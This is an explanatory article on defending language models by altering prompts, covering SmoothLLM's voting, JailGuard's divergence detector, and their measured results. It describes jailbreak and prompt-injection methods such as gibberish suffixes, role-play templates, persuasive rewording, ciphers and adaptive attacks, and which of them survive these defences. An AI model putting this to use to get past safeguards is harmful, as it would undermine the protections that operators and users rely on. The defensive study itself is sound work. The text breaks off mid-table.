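# Altering prompts to defend language models: punctuation insertion, targeted insertion, translation and their combination

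## Prompt attacks and the idea of altering the input

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as does a growing range of software that sorts mail, screens job applications or browses the web for its users. The text that goes into the model is its prompt. Some people write prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and one family of defences changes the prompt's wording before the model acts on it. A program might delete a few letters, scatter punctuation through the text, or translate it into another language and back. This approach relies on the fact that prompts crafted to manipulate a model often stop working after a small change of wording, while ordinary requests usually still work.

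### How a model receives a prompt

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), describes as "individual words or sub-word units". A common word usually makes one token and a misspelled word several, so a missing letter that a human reader would hardly notice can change the sequence the model receives. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. Software picks one, appends it, and the model repeats the calculation. *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore writes the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of these steps, each of which depends on the entire prompt and the answer up to that point.

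In most applications, the prompt combines a developer's instructions, a user's input, and text the program adds, such as an email or a web page. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is outside data, and || joins two strings end to end. Joining the strings does not mark d as material to work on rather than instructions to follow.

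Developers usually mark text with role tags, which label it as coming from the operator, the user, an outside tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much those tags count inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a passage. They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Style outweighed the tags, as text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average for the "reasoning" role under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user input. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through software tools) leak data, the success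 rate rose from 2% where the classifier showed the least role confusion to 70% where it showed the most.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Neither better prompts nor further training produced a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as good engineering practice that does "not create a hard security boundary".

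SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, in which an attacker types commands into a web form. Parameterised queries stop it by guaranteeing that the database never executes what a visitor typed. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only ever predicts the next token. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible for a large class of models, those in which instructions and data share embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens) and nothing else enforces a separation. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture, rotating the embeddings of data so that they differ from those of instructions. Its models separated the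 two better, even without safety training.

Altering the prompt requires no such rebuilding, and it works on models that a developer can reach only through another company's interface. It can lower the odds that an attack on a conventional model succeeds, but according to the 2026 proof, it cannot reduce them to zero.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Jin and colleagues trace the word to ordinary software, where hackers exploit flaws in a system to gain privileges its makers withheld. Suppose a company trains its customer-service chatbot never to swear. A customer asks for a swear word, and the chatbot politely refuses. The customer then sends a jailbreak that puts the same request inside a long piece of role-play, and the chatbot swears.

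People write many jailbreaks by hand, and some of these circulate as reusable templates. Others come from programs that search for a string of characters, often gibberish, to attach to a forbidden request. In a third kind, a second language model rewrites the request repeatedly until a version works. Inserting a comma or translating the prompt affects these kinds of attack quite differently.

A prompt injection is a set of instructions placed in text that the model processes, such as an email or a form field, to make it do something its user or operator did not ask for. *JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this hijacking and illustrates it with a spam filter that ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, an OpenAI model since replaced. The developer instructs the model to say whether a message is spam. The message is a lottery scam, but its sender has added instructions at the end, and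 the filter answers "Not spam".

Willison (2024), a programmer who writes often about the subject, titled a post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" after seeing people confuse the two. In a 2023 talk, collected in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), he describes injection as an attack on the applications that developers build on top of models, not on the models themselves. Ye and colleagues draw the line slightly differently, and also count as injection a jailbreak in which a user's message imitates the operator's instructions.

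The distinction matters to a defender because a successful jailbreak puts forbidden content in the answer, where a filter that scans for harmful text can detect it. A prompt injection can produce an answer such as "Not spam", which contains nothing objectionable and will pass the filter. The damage depends on what the application can do. Willison gives the example of an assistant with access to its owner's mailbox, where a stranger could send an email instructing it to forward private messages. He also quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who in October 2025 called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

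### Mutation operators and variants

Wang and colleagues divide defences into static ones, which analyse a prompt as it stands, and dynamic ones, which change it. A mutation operator, also called a "mutator", "perturbation" or "transformation", is a rule that turns a prompt into a slightly different one, called a variant. Most operators are random, so the same prompt yields a new variant on every run and an attacker cannot know in advance which characters will change.

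Zhang and colleagues group text operators by the size of the unit they work on. Applied to the question "What time does the museum open on Sunday?", some of them might give the following:

| Level | Operator | Possible variant |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Random deletion | What tme does the musum open on Sunday? |
| Character | Punctuation insertion | What time ; does the museum , open on Sunday? |
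| Word | Synonym replacement | What hour does the gallery open on Sunday? |
| Sentence | Round-trip translation | When is the museum open on Sundays? |

The character edits look sloppy but keep the question's meaning. The synonym and the translation change it, although they read smoothly. A gallery may be a different building from the museum, and someone who asks when a museum is open also wants to know when it closes.

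Operators also differ in where they edit. A random operator picks places without regard to content, while a targeted operator edits more heavily wherever a rule marks the text as likely to carry the attack. A system with several operators needs a combination policy to decide which one makes each variant.

### Where the operators come from

Nearly all of these edits began as a way to create more training examples when data was scarce. A text classifier, such as one that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, learns better from more examples, and researchers found that they could make extra ones by slightly altering those they had. *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) replaced some words with synonyms, inserted synonyms at random positions, swapped pairs of words, and deleted words at random. This raised the average accuracy of small neural networks by 3.0 percentage points when they were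 trained on only 500 sentences, and by 0.8 points when they were trained on the full datasets.

The method fails if an edit changes the right answer, so Wei and Zou checked for that. They trained a network on unaltered product reviews, fed it nine altered copies of each test sentence, and found that the copies were close to their originals in the network's internal representation. Changing about a tenth of the words worked best overall. Heavy deletion hurt performance badly, probably because a sentence that has lost half its words no longer makes sense.

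Random punctuation insertion followed two years later in *AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021), which argued that deletion and substitution lose information. The method draws a random number between one and a third of the sentence's length, picks that many positions, and inserts one of six marks at each (full stop, semicolon, question mark, colon, exclamation mark or comma). Every word stays in its original order. On full datasets, punctuation insertion raised the average score from 87.9% to 88.4%, while the four operations of 2019 lowered it to 86.3% in the same tests. Translation had also been used to create training data. Both papers cite earlier work on back-translation, including a 2018 study that made new training sentences by translating English text into French and back.

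Augmentation research therefore gives evidence that light edits leave ordinary text usable, but a defence must also defeat attacks, which that research does not study. The idea that noise can do this comes from image recognition, where a pixel change too small for a person to see can make a network misidentify an object.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied a remedy that wraps any image classifier f in a new classifier g. To classify an image x, the method adds random noise ε to many copies, runs f on each, and returns the commonest answer:

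g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ.

The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and, on one reading, drowns it out. Cohen and colleagues proved how large a change the vote withstands. If the top class wins with probability at least p_A and no other class exceeds p_B, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

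R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. For scale, a change of size 1.0 could move a single pixel all the way from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255. Protection costs accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the version best suited to changes of size 0.5 classified 67% of unaltered images correctly and guaranteed 49% against attack; for size 3.0 the figures fell to 44% and 12%.

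*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies the scheme to prompts, using random character edits instead of pixel noise. The guarantee does not automatically carry over, because it covers only limited changes to an otherwise benign input, whereas a jailbreak writer can compose the whole prompt, at any length.

### Three uses of an altered prompt

The simplest use is substitution, in which the system sends the model one altered variant in place of the original prompt. This adds little overhead beyond the edit itself. If the edit breaks an attack, the model refuses or does its proper job, but nobody learns that an attack took place. Every ordinary user also gets an answer to a slightly damaged question.

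In voting, the system makes several variants of the prompt, the model answers each one, and the majority result decides the outcome. SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, works this way. To defend against jailbreaks, voting requires a test that can tell harmful answers from refusals. Such a test is hard to devise for an injection whose only effect is to put two harmless words in the answer.

Comparing the answers makes that test unnecessary. The system again collects answers to several variants of the prompt, but it computes their response divergence, which measures how much the answers differ from one another, and flags the prompt if this number passes a threshold. Zhang and colleagues built the JailGuard detector on this principle.

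The spam filter shows how the three methods differ. Suppose the system makes eight variants of the scam message, and the edits break the injected instructions in five of them. Substitution gives the right or wrong answer depending on which variant it uses. Voting returns "spam" by five to three. Comparison raises an alarm because the answers disagree, whichever is correct. If the edits had broken the instructions in only two variants, voting would have let the scam through, but comparison could still have detected the disagreement. Voting and comparison each take eight calls to the model instead of one.

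### How researchers score a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that achieve their aim. Robey and colleagues compute it by running n attack prompts, scoring each answer 1 if it is objectionable and 0 if it is not, and dividing the total by n.

Detectors need other measures. Recall is the share of attack prompts that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate (many papers say "false positive rate") is the share of ordinary prompts that it wrongly flags. Both are needed to judge a detector. Zhang and colleagues tested one that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught 99.43% of the attacks but let through only 5.77% of the ordinary prompts, a false alarm rate of about 94%.

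Recall and attack success rate do not add up to 100%, because the model may still refuse an attack that the detector misses. Zhang and colleagues reduced this discrepancy by keeping only attack prompts that had already succeeded against their target model.

Precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, depends heavily on how common attacks are. On 400 attacks and 600 ordinary prompts, the same proportions as in the JailGuard text tests, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would flag 320 attacks and 60 ordinary prompts, for a precision of 84%. On 10,000 prompts that include only ten attacks, the same detector would flag eight attacks and 999 ordinary prompts, and its precision would fall below 1%. Published figures for precision and accuracy (the share of all prompts sorted correctly) come mostly from test sets with a far higher share of attacks than a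 typical service would receive. The false alarm rate is therefore usually more informative for someone deciding whether to deploy a defence.

All of these scores also depend on the attacker. An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows the defence and aims to defeat it. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that stronger adversaries had broken many image defences that looked sound when published, and the same has happened with language models. Willison reports on an October 2025 study by fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences against jailbreaks and injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the majority of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The study did not test SmoothLLM or JailGuard. Still, a low attack success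 rate on a fixed collection of older prompts is evidence only about attackers who did not know about the defence.

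## Why crafted prompts break more easily than ordinary ones

A defence that alters prompts works only if attack prompts rely on their exact form more than ordinary requests do. If that is true, the right amount of editing ruins most attacks but leaves most ordinary requests intelligible, so a defender can edit every incoming prompt without knowing which ones are attacks. Otherwise, editing damages ordinary prompts without providing any protection.

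There is good reason to expect some jailbreaks to break more easily than ordinary prompts when their text is altered. A question about a museum's opening hours works in thousands of wordings, including misspelled ones, because the model has learned from text full of misspellings. A jailbreak has to get past training that normally produces a refusal. Some do this with a string of gibberish, found by a program that tries many strings and keeps one that works. An ordinary search of this kind never checks whether similar strings also work, and most don't, so a random change to the chosen string usually makes it fail. A jailbreak that gets the same answer by telling a good story should survive a few typing errors, because they don't change the story.

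The premise therefore needs separate tests on attacks that depend on exact characters, on a long template or role-play, on plain persuasive meaning, and on an encoding. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a further sign that jailbreaks do not form a single class. It plots how the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B internally represents seven families of jailbreak. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts. This evidence is only suggestive, because such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to three.

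### SmoothLLM step by step

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues published in October 2023 and revised in June 2024, works as follows.

1. A program makes N copies of the prompt and edits q% of the characters in each. It edits the whole prompt, because it does not know where an attack sits or whether there is one.
2. The model answers each copy separately.
3. A test called JB marks each answer 1 if it is objectionable and 0 if it is not.
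4. If more than half of the answers score 1, the system returns one of those answers. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

The program can make three kinds of edit. An insert edit picks q% of the characters at random and adds a random character after each. A swap edit picks characters the same way but replaces them with random ones. A patch edit replaces an unbroken run of characters that makes up q% of the prompt. The question "What time does the museum open on Sunday?" has 41 characters, so at q = 10% a swap edit would change four of them.

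Under the rule in the fourth step, a tie counts as a successful defence because it does not exceed one half. The attack must therefore work on at least four of six copies, or on both copies if there are only two. The defence also somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary tasks.

### The guarantee and its assumption

Robey and colleagues derived a formula for how often the vote should succeed, under a simplifying assumption about the attack. The attack prompt consists of a forbidden request G followed by a suffix S that the attacker appends. The suffix is *k-unstable* if the jailbreak fails when at least k of the suffix's characters are changed and works when fewer are.

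Let α be the probability that one edited copy defeats the attack. The program edits the copies independently, so the number of copies that defeat the attack behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The chance of exactly t heads is C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), where C(N, t) counts the ways to choose t copies out of N. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies defeat the attack, so the defence success probability is

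DSP = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

With N = 6 copies, the vote defeats the attack 98.3% of the time if each copy does so with probability α = 0.8. If α = 0.3, the vote succeeds only 25.6% of the time, which is worse than sending a single edited copy. The break-even point for six copies is near α = 0.35. With ten copies, the vote's success rate rises to 99.4% at α = 0.8 and falls to 15.0% at α = 0.3. Voting amplifies the effect of the edits on a single copy, so adding copies doesn't help when an edit rarely breaks the attack.

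What remains is α itself. A swap edit hits M = ⌊qm⌋ of the prompt's m characters. The attack fails if at least k of those fall inside the suffix, which has m_S characters. The chance that exactly i of them do is the number of ways to pick i suffix characters and M − i others, divided by the number of ways to pick any M characters:

α ≈ Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S.

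The exact version also allows for the 1% of replacements that happen to reproduce the original character, since the program draws from an alphabet of 100. (The 2023 proof prints C(M, i) as the first factor. The correct count is C(m_S, i).)

Robey and colleagues generated suffixes for Llama 2, a Meta model of 2023. The prompts averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. At q = 5%, the program swaps eight characters. α is then about 0.99 if two changes are enough to break the suffix, about 0.51 if it takes five, and about 0.01 if it takes eight. With sixteen swaps, the last figure rises to about 0.8. The guarantee thus depends on k, the number of changes needed, which the defender does not know and has to estimate from attacks already seen.

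### Attacks that depend on exact characters

The suffixes came mostly from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search program that queries a model about 256,000 times to produce each suffix. Without a defence, they had a 98% success rate on Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot released in 2023. With swap edits and more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2.

Most of the benefit came cheaply. Robey and colleagues also ran the defence with only two copies, one more query than an undefended model needs, and edited 10% of the characters:

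| Model | No defence | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

Patch edits, which change a single run of consecutive characters, did worst, probably because they can miss the characters the attack depends on. SmoothLLM also worked against suffixes transferred from another model. Those that GCG found on Vicuna succeeded 28.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 24.9% on Google's PaLM 2, and SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1%.

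Three details of the experiments make the results somewhat less reliable. The figures for models such as GPT-3.5 come from the best of 30 combinations of N and q, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. Robey and colleagues also point out that 24 of the 520 test requests are for nearly the same thing. Finally, for GCG, the JB test counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, such as an apology, as a jailbreak. At q = 20% the model sometimes replied that the prompt made no sense, which the test also counted as a jailbreak, so with few copies, heavier editing could appear to make the defence worse.

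The basic finding nonetheless held on a later model with a stricter judge. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as a successful attack. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 13% to 2%.

The k-unstable assumption itself has fared less well. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how an attack's success falls as more of its suffix changes, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. If suffixes were k-unstable, success would drop to zero at k changes. Instead it fell steeply at first and then levelled off above zero. A curve of this form fitted well in every combination they tried:

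success after i changes ≈ a · e^(−b·i) + c.

For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 under swap edits, the fit gave a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. The fitted attack success rate is about 30% with no edits and 4.4% after six, and it levels off at 1.3% as edits increase. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each edit hits one of them with probability p, the chance that i edits all miss is (1 − p)^i, which decays exponentially. If so, each edit in this example had about a 31% chance of breaking the attack.

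So the original assumption treats every attack as working until k characters change and as failing after that, although many fail sooner and a few still work after k changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra use a weaker assumption. They call a suffix *(k, ε)-unstable* if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. The lower bound on α becomes (1 − ε) times the probability that at least k edits land in the suffix, and the voting formula does not change. Setting ε to zero assumes that no attack survives k or more changes.

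Suppose a company running Llama 2 accepts ε = 5%. The fitted curve falls below 5% at six changes, so k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, α is at least 0.93, and ten copies comfortably exceed a target of 95%. Patch edits are less efficient, since changing ten characters still left an attack success rate of nearly 10%. The company would have to refit the curve for every model, attack and type of edit. The result also applies only to an attacker who does not adapt to the defence.

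### Templates and role-play

A long template wraps the forbidden request in a story, a persona or a set of invented rules. It typically has hundreds of words, and much of what they convey is redundant. Wang and colleagues included such attacks in the same test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with SmoothLLM swapping 10% of the characters. Some of their results were:

| Attack | Where its force lies | No defence | SmoothLLM |
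|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Exact characters | 13.0% | 2.0% |
| Templates collected from the web | Long template | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| LLM-Fuzzer (a program that varies templates) | Long template | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| TAP (a language model that rewrites the request) | Persuasive meaning | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| ActorAttack (a request spread over several turns) | The conversation | 22.7% | 89.3% |

The collected templates are the cleanest test of the premise that crafted prompts break more easily than ordinary ones, because the defended and undefended models received the same 1,000 prompts. LLM-Fuzzer and TAP were run again on the defended system, so they could adjust to it. SmoothLLM raised the number of templates that succeeded from 78 to 115.

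Across nine attacks, SmoothLLM raised the average success rate from 23.7% to 30.3%, the worst result of any defence in the comparison. ActorAttack alone accounts for the rise, since the average over the other eight attacks barely changed (23.8% without SmoothLLM, 23.0% with it). Wang and colleagues conclude that random character edits help mainly against adversarial suffixes.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, looked for the assumption behind this failure. They gathered 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including role-plays, personas, hypothetical scenarios and persuasive rewordings. They called these prompts semantic, meaning that the text is fluent and has no compact part whose removal would stop it working. They predicted how each defence would behave if its assumption failed, then tested the predictions on six open-weight models of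 14 to 35 billion parameters. For SmoothLLM they used ten copies with swap edits at 10%.

If the attack is spread across the whole prompt, and breaking it takes more changes than the program makes, the formula predicts that α falls to about zero and the vote returns whatever the undefended model would have done. Mean attack success went from 13.33% to 15.17%, close to this prediction.

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts even without a defence, so SmoothLLM could not improve their results, which is not apparent from the mean. With SmoothLLM, attack success fell from 56% to 49% on IBM's Granite 4.1 but rose from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupts the surface text on which a model learned to refuse, and that this makes a borderline model comply. The rise on Phi-4 is significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but it is the largest of 30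 comparisons and they did not correct for that number, so chance may explain it. Both results are consistent with the view that character edits do not reliably stop such prompts, but more evidence is needed to show that the edits make a model less safe.

The same audit also tested a more drastic published defence, Erase-and-Check, which deletes text from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. This should work when the attack is in a suffix. Against the semantic prompts, attack success was 13.16% whether the program deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the text. Since deleting up to half of a prompt made no difference, scattered typing errors are unlikely to make any.

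### Persuasive prompts

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is one of the attacks that use a second language model to reword the request. Its prompts read as normal prose, with no gibberish to disturb. Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on them with ten copies and q = 5%:

| Target model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
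| GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 4% | 1% |

The attacks' success rates fell by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4. On the same set of forbidden requests, a suffix attack's success rate fell from 58% to 1% on Vicuna.

GPT-3.5 looks like an exception, and the middle column suggests why. A perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text, had almost no effect on the PAIR prompts for Vicuna and GPT-4, but it stopped most of those for GPT-3.5. The prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 were therefore probably stranger, and character edits break strange text most easily.

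Kumarappan and Mehrotra found the same contrast in their decay curves. As the number of edits grew, the success rate of PAIR prompts fell more slowly than that of GCG suffixes and levelled off at a higher value. They attribute "syntactic fragility" to GCG and "semantic resilience" to PAIR. A defender could still obtain a guarantee against PAIR, but only by requiring more changed characters or accepting a larger ε.

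The premise that crafted prompts break more easily than ordinary ones is weakest for persuasive prompts. Ordinary requests survive a few typing errors because the model recovers their meaning from the remaining words. A persuasive jailbreak works through its meaning, so it survives for the same reason. An edit strong enough to destroy that meaning would destroy an ordinary request too.

### Encoded requests

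Some attackers write the forbidden request in a cipher or hide it inside a template that looks like program code. An encoded prompt contains a message and the text that gets the model to decode it, and either can break separately. A random edit to a letter-for-letter cipher spoils only the letter it hits, so the model would decode a request with a typing error. An edit that breaks the text prompting the model to decode could stop the attack.

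The results of *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, fit this division. It tested SemanticSmooth, a defence that votes as SmoothLLM does but has a second model summarise the prompt instead of adding random characters. Summarising cut the success of a code-template attack from 59% to 2%, because the summary did not preserve the template. Against a cipher attack, the same defence raised success from 1% to 10%. The premise that crafted prompts break more easily can therefore hold for one encoding and fail for another, depending on what the edit breaks.

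### Attackers who know about the defence

One objection to all the favourable results is that the attacks weren't designed to defeat SmoothLLM. GCG suffixes are fragile because the search looks for a string that works once. An attacker who knows that the defender will edit the prompt at random can search for a string that still works after most edits. The attacker can't predict which characters will change on a given run, but can know that some will and roughly how many.

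Robey and colleagues tried to answer this with their own attack. GCG uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output. It cannot run directly on SmoothLLM, because random sampling and a yes-or-no vote have no gradient. The researchers therefore built an approximation of the defended model that does have gradients, optimised suffixes against it, and tried them on the real defence. These suffixes were no stronger than ones made for an undefended model.

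That is a fair first test, though not a strong one. The stand-in alters tokens, whereas the real defence alters characters, and the attack may have failed because of that difference. The test also used only one kind of search, on models from 2023. The lack of a gradient obstructs only methods that need one, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient methods on text as unreliable in general. Robey and colleagues call for research into more robust attacks, including ones that use meaningful text where GCG appends nonsense.

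The SmoothLLM paper also argues that attacks take far longer to compute than the defence. Finding one GCG suffix took 90 minutes or more on the hardware used, while defending against it took about four seconds. This comparison somewhat favours the defence, because an attacker can reuse a suffix that works, while the defender must generate N answers to every prompt from every user. Persuasive prompts weaken the argument further, since PAIR's already survive about half the time on Vicuna and GPT-4 without being designed to withstand the defence. The prompts that Pratap and colleagues collected from public sources were not aimed at SmoothLLM either.

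Results for other defences are not encouraging. In the October 2025 study that Willison reported, Nasr and colleagues examined twelve defences. They criticise developers for typically testing a defence on a fixed list of prompts that once worked against an earlier model, or on a standard attack program that nobody has adjusted to the defence. Two of the twelve defences add text to the prompt to keep the model on its user's task. Attack success against them was as low as 1% on a fixed set of injections, but exceeded 95% when the attacks were adapted to the defence. The study also included a contest with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario.

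The same pattern appears in prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in outside text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past each of eight published defences more than half of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that a detector that scores ten per cent better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder to evade, and that lasting defences use signals an attacker cannot easily change.

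These results do not settle how SmoothLLM would fare, but they shift the burden of proof. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a hint about which defences can hold. It tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried more than 20,000 times to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only a filter in ordinary application code held. It checked each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. An altered prompt still goes to the model, and whether the attack works depends on how the model responds. Altering the prompt therefore belongs with the defences that broke, unless something outside the model also checks the answers.

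## How the answers to altered copies become a verdict

SmoothLLM can vote by checking each answer for stock refusal phrases. This suits jailbreaks, because a model usually either complies with a forbidden request or refuses it. Under prompt injection, though, the spam filter answers "Not spam" if the injected instructions work and "Spam" if an edit breaks them. Neither answer contains a refusal, so the vote comes out the same whether the attack controlled every copy or none. When Zhang and colleagues used SmoothLLM with swap edits as a detector, it flagged 8.6% of injections, only slightly more than the 6.1% of ordinary prompts it flagged by mistake.

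### JailGuard step by step

JailGuard compares the answers with one another instead. Zhang and colleagues first posted it in 2023 and published it in a journal in December 2025.

1. A program makes N = 8 variants of the prompt, drawing an operator at random from a pool of three for each one.
2. The model answers every variant.
3. A language-processing library looks up a vector for each word of an answer (a list of numbers, similar for words that occur in similar contexts) and averages them. Answer i thus becomes a single vector Vᵢ.
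4. The program computes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, Sᵢⱼ = (Vᵢ · Vⱼ) / (‖Vᵢ‖ ‖Vⱼ‖). This equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The results fill an N × N matrix.
5. It divides each row of the matrix by the row's sum, giving Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / (Sᵢ₁ + … + Sᵢₙ). Each row now adds up to 1, like a probability distribution, and describes how answer i relates to all the answers.
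6. It compares every pair of rows using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another: Dᵢⱼ = Σ Qᵢ(k) · ln(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)), summed over k. Identical rows give zero.
7. If any Dᵢⱼ reaches the threshold of 0.02, JailGuard flags the prompt as an attack.

JailGuard has a separate rule that flags any prompt whose answers all contain a refusal phrase, regardless of the values in the matrix. Without it, JailGuard would miss a jailbreak that the edits break in all eight variants, because the model would give eight similar refusals and the divergence would stay near zero. The rule also flags an innocent question that an overcautious model refuses every time.

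The rule has no counterpart for injections. If the edits break an injection in all eight variants, the spam filter answers "Spam" eight times. These answers don't diverge and none contains a refusal, so JailGuard lets the prompt through. If the application then sends the model the original message, the injection can still work.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three variants. The first two answers are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.98, and the third has a similarity of 0.60 to each of them. The matrix and its normalised rows are:

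| | Similarities | Row sum | Normalised row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.60 | 2.58 | 0.388, 0.380, 0.233 |
| Answer 2 | 0.98, 1.00, 0.60 | 2.58 | 0.380, 0.388, 0.233 |
| Answer 3 | 0.60, 0.60, 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.273, 0.273, 0.455 |

The divergence between the first two rows is about 0.0002, a hundredth of the threshold. From the first row to the third it is about 0.106, five times the threshold, so JailGuard flags the prompt. Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and from the third row to the first it is 0.118, which is also above the threshold.

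A single differing answer can also decide the verdict in a larger set. By the same arithmetic, if seven of eight answers are identical, the eighth triggers an alarm once its similarity to the others drops below about 0.75. A majority vote would not raise an alarm in this case, because seven of the eight answers agree.

For the attack on the spam filter, Zhang and colleagues report a divergence of 1.12, more than fifty times the threshold. SmoothLLM's vote on the same attack was "not spam". An ordinary request for web code that displays a "fake chatbot" conversation had divergences between 0.002 and 0.013, so JailGuard let it pass. A detector that asked a language model to judge the prompt itself had blocked that request, apparently because of the word "fake".

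### The test set and the choice of threshold

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 4,000 text attacks and 6,000 ordinary prompts, using GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 as the target. The attacks were 2,000 jailbreaks of seven kinds and 2,000 injections of five kinds.

To verify the jailbreaks, the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how fully it violated OpenAI's policies and kept only the prompts that scored 5. Two of them then checked every remaining case by hand, which took each about ten days, and a third helped settle disagreements. The two checkers agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, where 1 means complete agreement after allowing for chance). The researchers verified the injections with an existing test program. The ordinary prompts came from public collections of instructions and included common-sense questions, role-play and logic problems.

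The twelve kinds differ greatly in size. Only two of 300 prompts from one jailbreak method passed the checks. The published percentages imply that two other kinds, templates collected from the web and attacks built on known gaps in safety training, account for 1,611 of the 2,000 jailbreaks. None of the seven kinds is a gibberish suffix like those GCG produces, so the comparison between the two defences omits the attacks that SmoothLLM handles best.

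The researchers chose the threshold of 0.02 by trying values between 0.001 and 1 on a random 70% of the data. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. For most text operators, accuracy peaked between 0.01 and 0.05 and stayed around 80% up to 0.1, so the exact value matters little on these data. The researchers also chose the operators and their probabilities on 70% of the data, but the headline results cover the whole set, including the part used for tuning, which probably makes JailGuard look slightly better than it is. They warn that the settings are specific to one model and that developers should tune them again before deployment.

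The other parts of the measure matter less. On 1,000 prompts, the average accuracy of eight single operators was 81.70% with the original word vectors, 81.90% with those of a larger library and 80.20% with those of BERT, an older language model. Comparing the rows by mean squared difference instead of Kullback-Leibler divergence lowered the average from 80.40% to 78.20%.

### Divergence against refusal keywords

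JailGuard differs from SmoothLLM in how it edits prompts and how it judges the answers. To test the effect of the judging method alone, Zhang and colleagues kept JailGuard's variants and changed only how the verdict is reached. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the accuracy and recall they published.

| Verdict on the same variants | Accuracy | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
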